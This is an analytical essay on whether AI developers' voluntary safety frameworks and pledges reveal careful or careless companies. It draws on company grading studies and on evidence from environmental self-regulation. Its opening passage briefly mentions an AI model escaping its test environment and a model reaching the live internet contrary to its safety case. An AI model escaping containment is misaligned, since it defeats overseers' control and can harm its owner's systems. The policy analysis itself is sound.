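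But a careless developer would also have had reasons to pause. Another break-in might have brought lawsuits or new laws, and a model that can escape its test environment can damage its owner's systems too. Suppose 60% of developers are careful, and half of those would pause after a break-in. If only 20% of careless developers would do the same, a pause raises outsiders' confidence that a developer is careful from 60% to 79%. If publicity leads 40% of careless developers to pause, a pause raises that confidence only to 65%.

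For that reason, the September pause may be stronger evidence about OpenAI than the August one. The incident that prompted it was much less harmful than the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI did much more than stop the run involved. But the incident came only two months after the break-in, when another would have damaged the company most. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was costly in a different way, because OpenAI gave up sales of a nearly finished product.

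How OpenAI revises its framework will help show how much the pauses meant. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company began the rewrite just as models were reaching the thresholds it first set out in 2023. Taken alone, the timing is suspicious. But OpenAI says it aims to go further than the existing framework, and by November it had introduced safety cases (written arguments, with evidence, that a model is safe enough) and a review before each stage of a model's development and use. The key provision restricts work on a Critical model until its safeguards are good enough. Keeping it would mean OpenAI could face more decisions like the one in August, while replacing it with a general duty to manage risk would follow Anthropic's example.

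### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three developers started later. Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and had reached version 3.1 by April 2026. In September 2025 it added a threshold for models that could harmfully manipulate people on a large scale, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. The two companies had studied similar systems but disagreed about whether their frameworks should cover this danger. Neither choice is good evidence of how careful a developer is, because a careful one might reasonably decide to cover manipulation in another policy.

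Meta published a Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 and has since replaced it with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework the same month and said it would revise it within three months. The finished version came out in August 2025, about three months late. A missed deadline is easier to observe than most changes of wording, but it is weak evidence of carelessness because a careful company that is short-staffed could miss one too.

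### Do the revisions tell developers apart?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published pledges have become more alike. Both companies have removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the list of dangers that trigger safeguards, and both let rivals' behaviour affect what they must do. Both also now keep a separate document for their legal duties, as OpenAI (2026) explained when it published its own in May. If the remaining voluntary terms are undemanding enough for any developer to accept, outsiders again can't use them to tell careful developers from careless ones. This is the pooling outcome, which a pledge of strictness 1 produces in the worked example.

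The original pledges probably did not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. A dozen companies adopted similar frameworks within a few years, and none had yet had to follow the most demanding terms. If Karnofsky is right that no leading company would ever have paused for long because of such a policy, the revisions removed very little information and mainly showed readers that they had read too much into the pledges. A government is better off learning this before it relies on a pause.

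The order in which companies revise also matters, because a less careful company can more easily follow Anthropic, which had the strongest reputation for caution and explained its change at length. Williams and Freund worry that others will cite version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own pledges without copying the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. A company that did this would show that it wanted only the weaker pledges. A developer that also copied the reports and the Roadmap would be harder to judge.

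The companies' conduct has varied more than their texts, although people interpret that conduct differently. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed version 3.0 among the reasons to doubt Anthropic, along with its heavy spending on computing and on automating its own research. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes Amodei's reply, a list of decisions that had cost the company money or slowed it down. They included the delayed release of Mythos, its dispute with the Department of Defense, its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies and a contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each decision.

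A critic could also attribute OpenAI's pauses to self-interest. But any single motive would explain fewer of these decisions as they became more numerous and varied. A company might refuse the Pentagon's terms to please consumers, and delay a model to avoid blame for cyberattacks, but neither motive explains both decisions. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in the same month it refused the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after loosening its framework in 2025. The direction of either company's latest revision would have been a poor predictor of its next costly decision.

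Karnofsky hopes that outsiders will compare developers' Risk Reports instead of the policies that require them. He admits that nothing in Anthropic's policy prevents a company from publishing an empty report. A rich but careless developer could also pay good writers to produce a long and impressive one. The hardest passages to fake are those a careless company would most like to leave out, such as OpenAI's acknowledgement in September that its safety case had wrongly assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

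## Do developers that pledge more behave more carefully?

If pledges separate careful developers from careless ones, developers with stricter pledges should also take more precautions that are burdensome and easy to observe, such as giving outside testers several weeks with each new model. They should keep taking these precautions when a rival is about to launch something better. If careless developers sign strict pledges too, this pattern should be weak, or should disappear once competition gets tougher.

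Researchers and campaigners have graded AI companies several times since 2023. Their grades provide a rough check of whether companies with stricter pledges also act more carefully, but are much less useful for judging what happens under competition.

### The White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if, by the end of 2024, it had published evidence that it met the item. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

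The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 items (83%), followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple came last with 4 (13%). All 16 companies had made essentially the same promises, so the public could infer very little about a company's score from its signature alone. But the study can't show whether companies with stricter pledges behave better, since it compares companies that signed the same pledge and leaves out those that signed nothing.

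The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined that September. (This leaves out Apple, which signed in July 2024, only five months before the cut-off.) Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. However, six of those seven made up the Frontier Model Forum, and they averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. The gap may therefore reflect being a leading AI lab more than signing early.

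Some items were much harder to meet than others.

| Item | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report the safety evaluations | 5 |
| Test for every kind of risk that the White House listed | 2 |
| Share non-public safety information with the government | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described what its models could do, which also helps sell them. Only five reported their safety evaluations. The others had promised to publish theirs, so secrecy is no excuse, although some may not have released a model that the commitments covered. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the items on risk coverage and on sharing information with the government. Meeting these two items looks more like a real sacrifice, so it is probably better evidence of care than the total score.

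Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The paper gives an average score of 17%, or 23% if Palantir gets full marks instead of zero. A careful company might have good reasons not to describe its defences. It has less reason to hide a reward scheme for people who report flaws, since such a scheme works only if people know about it, yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment.

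A high score could also mean very little. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and audio, partly because those that made neither automatically got full marks, which were worth four items. A company that made only text models could therefore have matched Apple's total without doing anything else.

Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Some companies judged themselves even more generously. Salesforce, for example, cited its scheme for rewarding people who report flaws, without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems.

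The White House created no mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept their promises or to inform the public. In the worked example's terms, the penalty *k* was close to zero, because a company that did nothing was unlikely to be asked to explain itself. Wang and colleagues consider the lack of such a mechanism a basic design flaw, and suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, explaining what they did about each one.

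### Who delivered on the Seoul promise?

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks before the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise is easier to check because it had a deadline and anyone can see whether a framework exists. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published one by the end of May 2024, so keeping the promise required little new work from them.

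The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories after the deadline. Ten had failed to fulfil at least one part of the promise, and six got an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, describes the same results as six companies complying fully, four complying partly and six falling short.

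According to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, an article from the British security think tank RUSI, the organisers of the Paris summit did not schedule time for companies to report on whether they had kept their promises. A company loses little by breaking a promise if nobody asks about it when it falls due.

Four more companies had joined the original 16, making 20. Twelve had published frameworks by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and the number was still twelve in December. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, almost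 16 months after the deadline.

A staff shortage might excuse a few months' delay, but missing the deadline by more than a year is some evidence that a company doesn't take its promise seriously.

Publishing a framework is limited evidence that a developer is careful, because the framework may promise very little. In Seoul, developers promised not to develop or deploy models with intolerable risks. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting deployment in nine. Cohere's had neither, and only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

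### Do stricter frameworks go with better conduct?

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They deducted marks for phrases like "may consider" and took firm promises at face value, so their scores are a rough measure of *s*, the strictness of a pledge.

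Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision on each point from its peers would have scored 51%, so every company could have promised much more without inventing anything.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their promises. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce AI's risks, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators. Seven outside experts on AI and its governance then graded the companies in six areas. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and not all of them graded every area.

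The table compares the 2025 framework scores with some of the institute's 2026 grades. "Testing" is what the institute calls risk assessment, which covers the tests companies actually ran. "Current harms" covers results on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use, among other things.

| Developer | Framework score | Testing | Current harms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- | C+ |
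| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D- | F | F |
| Z.ai | No framework | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | F | C- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F | F |

Among the five developers with frameworks, those that promised more tended to get better overall grades. The two rankings differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, whose framework scores are one point apart. Unrelated rankings would match this closely about one time in 24. Without xAI, that chance rises to one in six, so the result depends heavily on a single company.

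Having a framework is much less closely associated with good results on current harms than with published testing. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no frameworks, but they did better there than Meta and xAI, which have them. If an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0, the five developers with frameworks averaged about 1.5 for current harms, and the four without them averaged about 1.0. For testing, the averages were 1.8 and 0.

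The frameworks may still be useful. They mostly deal with catastrophes such as biological attacks, while the harms in the index include chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide and image generators that "undressed" real people. Companies with more users are also likely to have more incidents.

Meta and Google DeepMind show that promises and practice can differ widely. Stelling and colleagues rated Meta's framework slightly higher because it commits more explicitly to working out how a disaster might happen and to monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's framework leaves more to the company's discretion. But the project AI Lab Watch, which also considered the companies' research and their reports on individual models, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

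Some safety work is so demanding that even the companies with the strictest frameworks don't do it. None of the nine companies ran a controlled experiment on how much its flagship model would help people cause harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. These two measures can't distinguish the companies, just as a pledge of strictness 7 can't distinguish the two types of developer in the worked example, because it is too strict for either to sign.

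### What happened as competition rose?

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing their rivals' conduct. One of its experts thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". These four companies had the highest framework scores in the table, so strict pledges were not especially durable.

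But a company can keep up its safety work after changing its pledge, or cut that work while leaving the pledge as it was. The institute stopped gathering evidence before OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026, so its grades leave out some of the most costly decisions so far.

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge between the institute's winter and summer editions, and its overall grade was C+ in both. If customers and recruits react as the institute did, the reputational penalty for dropping a pledge is small. However, the overall grade averages six areas, so a lower mark for the framework might not have changed it. The institute had also added two indicators and an expert, which makes the two grades harder to compare.

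xAI's record looks worse. Its draft framework, published in February 2025, contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyberattack ability. The company had said it would share evaluation results, but it released the model without a model card, the document that normally contains them. In August it published the final framework, and the thresholds were gone, as Stelling and colleagues report.

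xAI removed its draft thresholds just after a model had crossed them, and it had not published the tests that would have helped outsiders judge whether this was reasonable. A careless company would be more likely than a careful one to do both, although a careful company might also decide that its draft thresholds were badly chosen, and a draft isn't a firm promise.

### Care or paperwork?

All these grades depend on what companies choose to publish. Suppose two companies each meet 20 of the 30 White House items, but one publishes evidence for 18 and the other for 10. They would score 60% and 33% although they behave the same way. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a low score on another commitment could mean that a company didn't meet it or just didn't publish evidence. The Future of Life Institute also says it can't verify companies' claims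 and has to assume official reports are truthful.

The institute's overall grade also partly measures pledging. Five of its 37 indicators concern whether a company joined, reported to or endorsed something, such as the Seoul commitments or the institute's own survey. Another of the five covers a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Companies without frameworks also got slightly higher marks if they had signed relevant commitments. A company that pledges more will therefore tend to score better even if it does nothing else.

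The two sets of grades in the table aren't fully independent either. The institute graded safety frameworks using SaferAI's criteria and some of the evidence SaferAI had collected, so the two groups may agree partly because they looked at the same documents in the same way.

Expert advice can also raise a developer's score. G42 came third of twelve in SaferAI's grading, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, as its researchers disclose. The help may well have made G42 safer, but a careless company could also hire experts who know what graders look for.

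Large AI labs have more staff to write reports and more journalists asking to see them. The Frontier Model Forum also publishes technical reports that help its members put their commitments into practice. These advantages could explain much of its members' lead on the White House items. Apple came last despite being one of the largest companies in the world, so size isn't the whole explanation. It had less time than the others, and AI models were a smaller part of its business.

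Mistral told the news agency AFP that the institute's approach doesn't suit companies like itself, which let people download and modify their models (The Straits Times, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*). This may explain some of Mistral's low marks, but not its failure to publish the framework it promised in Seoul.

New laws make recent improvements harder to interpret. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published fuller frameworks as deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. Meta, one of the five, rose from sixth place to fourth. It may have become more careful, or may have been preparing to comply with the law.

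### Did the pledge reveal care or cause it?

Even with perfect information about how companies behave today, we couldn't tell whether pledges reveal which companies were already careful or make careless ones behave better. The difference may not matter to a customer choosing a supplier today, but it matters once a company revises its pledge, because the revision may remove a careless company's only restraint.

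Researchers could learn more by comparing how companies' behavior changes after they sign with how it changes at companies that don't sign. The table gives made-up figures for the share of major models released with a full safety report.

| What happened | Signatories before | Signatories after | Others before | Others after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pledge revealed companies that were already careful | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
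| The pledge changed the companies that signed | 40% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| A new law changed every company | 40% | 80% | 40% | 80% |

Anyone who looked only at signatories after they had signed would see 80% in every row. Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories after they had signed, so their results fit all three explanations. But the companies signed at three different times, so researchers could still compare Apple's record before July 2024 with the records of companies that had already signed.

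The comparison would have to start well before the signing date, because companies might change their conduct in preparation for a pledge, as the governments in von Stein's study did. But some AI developers had released few models before their first pledges, so there may be little earlier record to examine.

Another test is whether a developer becomes less careful after it revises a pledge. Anthropic has not been bound by its old pause pledge since February 2026. If its testing and safeguards stay as strong as before, the pledge was probably not the reason for them. If they get steadily worse while its models become more dangerous, the pledge may have been making the company more careful. Outsiders would also have to allow for changes in the law and in competition over the same period.

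The most useful evidence would probably come from the weeks around a rival's launch. Suppose two developers each normally give outside testers six weeks with a new model. When a rival releases a better model, one developer cuts this to five weeks and the other cuts it to one. An annual grade might never show this difference, because the two developers look identical in quiet periods.

The testers could supply the dates, so researchers wouldn't have to rely on the developers' accounts. Launches that surprised the industry would be the most informative, because a developer that expects a rival's launch can finish its testing early. Five developers with four major releases a year each would provide 40 observations in two years. The observations would come from only five companies, but researchers could compare each company's behavior under more and less pressure.

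## What happened to voluntary pledges in other industries?

Only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks, so a single company can change the result of any comparison. Environmental programmes offer much larger samples, with thousands of companies that joined and thousands more that didn't. Since 1987 the US government has also required factories to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they made a pledge. Researchers can therefore check whether cleaner companies are more likely to join, and what happens when pledges fall due.

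### Who joined Responsible Care?

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, an environmental and safety programme that all its members had to adopt. Jennifer Nash writes in a chapter on such programmes that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that people distrust or think inherently unsafe.

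Responsible Care listed over 100 management practices but did not require any specific reduction in pollution. Each company chose its own targets, as AI developers choose their own thresholds, and reported its own progress to the association every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

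King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with non-members among about 1,500 chemical companies. They used emissions from 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size that made similar products. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members in 1990, as were companies in dirtier parts of the industry. Large and well-known companies also joined more often.

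King and Lenox suggest that dirty companies had more to gain from membership because they faced more lawsuits, inspections and protests, and could cite the programme as evidence that they had not been negligent. Protection from lawsuits would attract careless AI developers for the same reason.

But the difference was fairly small. Based on the averages and correlations that King and Lenox report, members were dirtier than non-members by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. If emissions in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen member would be dirtier than a randomly chosen non-member about 58% of the time. People who took membership as a sign that a company was cleaner were therefore mistaken, since members were slightly more likely to be dirtier.

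Members did not reduce their emissions faster than non-members, which suggests that joining was not a reliable sign that a dirty company wanted to improve. After the programme began, the average non-member's yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing public attention to them.

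The evidence that members improved more slowly is weaker than the evidence that they didn't improve faster. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, members' slower improvement relative to their sectors was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have counted their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. And a company could have improved in ways the emissions data don't cover, such as training its suppliers.

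### Expulsion and outside inspectors

Responsible Care could have attracted dirty companies because of its rules or because of something peculiar to the chemical industry. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises a study by Lenox and Nash of four trade-association programmes, which covered over 4,000 US companies making chemicals, textiles, or pulp and paper. Members tended to be dirtier than other companies in at least one programme and cleaner in another. Only the programmes that had expelled members for breaking the rules avoided attracting dirtier companies.

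The threat of expulsion could deter companies from joining and ignoring the rules, because the benefits of membership come over time. Suppose membership is worth 10 a year for six years, and joining costs 25 in fees and paperwork. A company that joins and ignores the rules gains 35 if nobody expels it. If the association expels it after two years, it has received only 20 and loses 5 overall.

This explanation fits the results, but Lenox presents it as speculation. The comparison covered thousands of companies but only four sets of rules, and the programmes differed in other ways too. An association might also find it easier to expel members if most of its members are already clean, so a clean membership could be the cause of expulsions rather than the result.

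Expulsion is also one of the few penalties a trade association can use. Lenox points out that fines could raise antitrust concerns, and a company can escape any penalty by leaving. Some clean companies may stay out because they don't want to be associated with dirtier members. Lenox mentions that some Wall Street analysts thought Responsible Care's members were too conservatively managed, which would give a small, clean and ambitious company another reason to avoid the programme.

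Companies that adopt ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, can choose to have an outside body certify them. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that adopting the standard improved their compliance with government regulations. Their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, reports that facilities that adopt it also pollute less on average. A customer can learn something from the certificate, whether the standard made facilities cleaner or the cleaner ones chose to adopt it. But obeying the law is a minimal requirement for a careful company, and a facility that adopts the standard may be making other improvements at the same time.

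Outside certification also seems to have sorted factories in Mexico by their compliance costs. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification* (Foster and Gutierrez, 2016) found that plants were more likely to seek a certificate under the country's Clean Industry Program if complying with environmental rules cost them less, which is close to the single-crossing condition. The authorities apparently used the certificates to decide where to send inspectors, which led to more inspections and better targeting. But Foster and Gutierrez inferred the plants' costs from a model rather than observing them directly, so the result depends on the model's assumptions.

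| Programme | Check on members | Who joined or how members compared |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Companies assessed themselves, and none were expelled | Dirtier companies joined more often |
| Trade programmes in Lenox's summary that avoided adverse selection | The association had expelled members | No tendency for dirtier companies to join |
| ISO 14001 | Optional outside certification | Members polluted less and complied better |
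| Clean Industry Program | Certification | Plants with lower compliance costs joined more often |

The pattern supports the theory, though the studies measure different things. The third row, for example, compares members with non-members without separating the effect of joining from differences in who joined. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found that facilities with larger total emissions were more likely to join the 33/50 Program, a voluntary US programme for reducing pollution. This may not be evidence of adverse selection, because total emissions are a poor measure of care: a big, clean factory can emit more than a small, dirty one. King and Lenox avoided this problem by adjusting for size.

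The US nuclear industry had a much stronger check. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspected members' plants, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission could act on the institute's findings. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its assessments to the commission, which carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, as a pact among leading AI developers would, but regulation had also reduced competition between them, a protection that AI developers don't have.

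Responsible Care changed after researchers measured its results. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the criticism by saying that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. That research depended on emissions data that companies were legally required to publish. The researchers might never have found the problem if they had relied on what members chose to say about themselves.

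### What happened when climate targets fell due?

In the 2010s, many companies set targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Companies could change most of these targets on their own, as AI developers can with their frameworks, but the targets had a number and a deadline. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. It used companies' reports to CDP, which runs the largest database of corporate climate disclosures, and counted only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought.

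| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on it before giving a final result | 320 | 31% |

In total, 320 companies stopped reporting on a target, more than three times as many as reported missing one. Some had replaced it with a more ambitious target for a later year, and the 320 as a group had cut emissions about as much as the companies that met their targets. But where Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from later emissions data, 63% of the targets that companies had stopped reporting on would have been missed. If the same was true of all 320, about 28% of the companies studied missed their targets, rather than the 8% that reported missing them.

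Only 15% of the vanished targets disappeared in 2020, so most companies did not wait for the deadline, and the pandemic can't explain most of the disappearances. Companies had less reason to keep their targets until the deadline because much of the reward came early. After they announced their targets, media coverage of them became more positive and rating agencies gave them higher environmental scores.

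Companies faced little penalty for missing a target. Jiang and colleagues compared companies that missed their targets with companies that met them, before and after the results came out, and found no significant difference in share prices, media sentiment, environmental scores or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. One agency did give lower scores to companies that had missed easy targets. With only 88 failures in the study, a small penalty could have gone undetected, but a large and general one would probably have shown up.

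One reason is that hardly anyone noticed. Jiang and colleagues found 78 sustainability reports from companies that had missed their targets, and only 26 of the reports acknowledged the failure. The media covered three of the 88 failures, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan. In the worked example, a penalty of 60 that falls on only three of 88 violators deters a careless company about as much as a guaranteed penalty of 2.

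All three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. Shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx fell by about 6% and 4%, adjusted for market movements, in the days after headlines about them appeared. Shareholders of both companies filed environmental proposals the next year. Two cases are too few to establish that the headlines caused the share falls or the proposals. But if they did, investors punished companies for honesty that others avoided by saying nothing. AI developers may benefit in the same way if their published accounts leave out changes to their frameworks.

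In countries that legally required environmental disclosure, just over a third of the targets vanished, compared with about a fifth elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure to report may prefer dropping a target to missing it publicly. Companies whose emissions got more media coverage met their targets more often and dropped them less often. Media scrutiny may have pushed them to keep their targets, or companies with good news may have attracted more coverage.

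The study has other weaknesses. Companies reported their own progress, and those that set targets had better environmental records than others in the database. The study also left out companies that stopped reporting to CDP, so it may understate how many pledges disappeared.

### Were the early joiners better?

Jiang and colleagues also found that companies that set their first climate targets later tended to have worse environmental records. They suggest that these companies may have seen that nobody was checking and set targets they didn't intend to meet. This would fit the pattern in the White House commitments, where early signatories did better than later ones. But a company might also wait longer for honest reasons, such as being in an industry where emissions are difficult to cut.

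In the chemical industry, companies that joined Responsible Care between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than non-members, but King and Lenox found no sign that the membership was getting worse over time or that clean companies were leaving. A programme that requires little of its members from the beginning can attract poor performers immediately.

Outsiders also learn less from a promise as it becomes more common. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of the large US companies in the S&P 500 disclosed a climate target in 2025. A customer choosing among them now has to check what each target requires and whether the company is meeting it.

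### Promises that investors disliked

Share prices can also show which promises investors expect to be expensive. In *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) used generative AI to find 2,417 climate target announcements and looked at how share prices reacted. Prices fell on average, and they fell more when the announcement was more credible. Companies with larger share price falls went on to cut their emissions more.

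Investors apparently expected only credible targets to cost money. This is encouraging for the use of pledges as signals, because the companies that took the bigger loss were also the ones that acted. A government or an engineer trying to identify a careful company could look for promises that its shareholders dislike.

The fall in the share price might reflect something else that investors knew, such as new regulation that would force a company to cut emissions anyway. In their other study, the same researchers found no significant price reaction to the 2020 targets, though that test had only 90 announcements.

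The companies had reasons to accept the loss. Some expected to benefit later, when climate regulation arrived, and some had tied executives' pay to environmental goals. Such a bonus can lead an executive to announce a target that shareholders would have rejected, so the announcement may reflect the pay contract more than the company's willingness to make sacrifices.

### The end of a bankers' alliance

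The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was a shared pledge that collapsed. Launched in 2021 with UN backing, it had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). The banks promised to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050. In March 2024 they tightened their rules to cover the emissions of clients whose share and bond issues they arranged, according to UNEP FI (2024), the UN body that convened the alliance.

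After Donald Trump won the US presidential election that November, the six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December and early January. Five leading Canadian banks soon followed. Some US lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025).

On 15 April 2025 the remaining members of the Net Zero Banking Alliance voted to loosen its rules. The old rules required members to align their targets with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. The new rule was "well below" 2°C while "striving for" 1.5°C, ESG Dive reported. Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* adds that the members also made targets optional. The alliance's chair said the looser rules reflected the slow pace of change in the real economy, according to *Net Zero Banking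 Alliance drops 1.5 target* (Furness, 2025).

Loosening the rules did not save the alliance, and it drove out at least one of the stricter members. BusinessGreen's *Net Zero Banking Alliance votes 'overwhelmingly' to loosen requirements* reports that the Dutch bank Triodos left in protest on the day of the vote. A bank that wants to show it is serious gains little from membership once less serious banks can stay without giving anything up. More big banks left over the summer, and the alliance closed on 3 October. Its guidance is still available to any bank.

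Leaving the alliance was weak evidence that a bank had never cared about its promise. American banks faced a new political penalty for belonging, much as Anthropic faced one for keeping its restrictions on military use, so even a bank willing to make some sacrifices might have left. Whether a bank kept its own targets was more informative. By March 2025, Wells Fargo had dropped its 2030 and 2050 goals, while the other five large US banks had kept theirs, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. The Sierra Club, a campaign group, considered the remaining targets too weak.

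This is one alliance with no comparison group, so it can't show whether membership changed what banks financed. Asset managers faced the pressure too. Their sister alliance suspended its work in January 2025, and that October it stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, as Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reported. Members of a shared pledge can all face the same pressure at once, and each departure makes the next one less noticeable.

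### How far does the comparison go?

There are too few AI developers for researchers to repeat the chemical study with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between Responsible Care's members and non-members, researchers would need about 200 companies in each group. With a dozen frameworks, they could distinguish only a very large difference from chance.

There are few enough leading AI developers that journalists, rivals and bloggers can follow each one closely, which nobody did for the 1,041 companies with climate targets. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, the news spread immediately. The penalty for openly abandoning a famous promise may be higher in AI than the climate evidence suggests, although an unannounced change to a footnote could still go unnoticed.

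AI also changes much faster. A tonne of carbon dioxide was the same in 2020 as in 2010, so researchers could compare a company's emissions with its target. A test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon may be out of date within a year, and so may the framework that requires it. King and Lenox's results came out about ten years after the chemical industry created its programme, and the study of the 2020 climate targets appeared in 2025. Evidence this late would be little use to a government deciding whether to trust an AI developer's current framework.

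The most serious difference is that factories release pollution every year, whereas AI safety frameworks are mainly about rare catastrophes. Outsiders can see that a polluting company is breaking its promise long before most of the damage is done. King and Lenox measured routine emissions and left out accidents, because accidents are too rare to reveal much about any one company. An AI developer could have an excellent record on everything outsiders can count and still be careless about the catastrophes its framework was written to prevent.

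## What would make a pledge costly to abandon?

Outsiders can't count rare catastrophes the way they measure a factory's emissions, so they have to ask what a developer would lose by abandoning its pledge. In the worked example, if developers can always drop a pledge of strictness 3, careless ones will decline to make it only if the penalty for dropping it is at least 60. A commitment device can help by lowering *q*, the chance that a developer can drop the pledge before it binds, by raising *k*, the penalty for dropping it, or by holding back part of the reward *V*.

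| Device | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws on safety frameworks | Raise *k* for hidden breaches | California's is in force, and New York's starts in January |
| Laws against deceptive claims | Raise *k* and can take back *V* | California is suing OpenAI |
| Outside auditors | Make breaches easier to notice | Six companies have agreed to hire one by 31 December |
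| Boards and trusts | Lower *q* | Anthropic's board must consult a trust |
| Notice periods | Lower *q* | Neither state law requires advance notice |
| Forfeitable bonds | Raise *k* | Neither state law requires one |
| Customer contracts | Lower *q* and hold back *V* | Depends on each contract |
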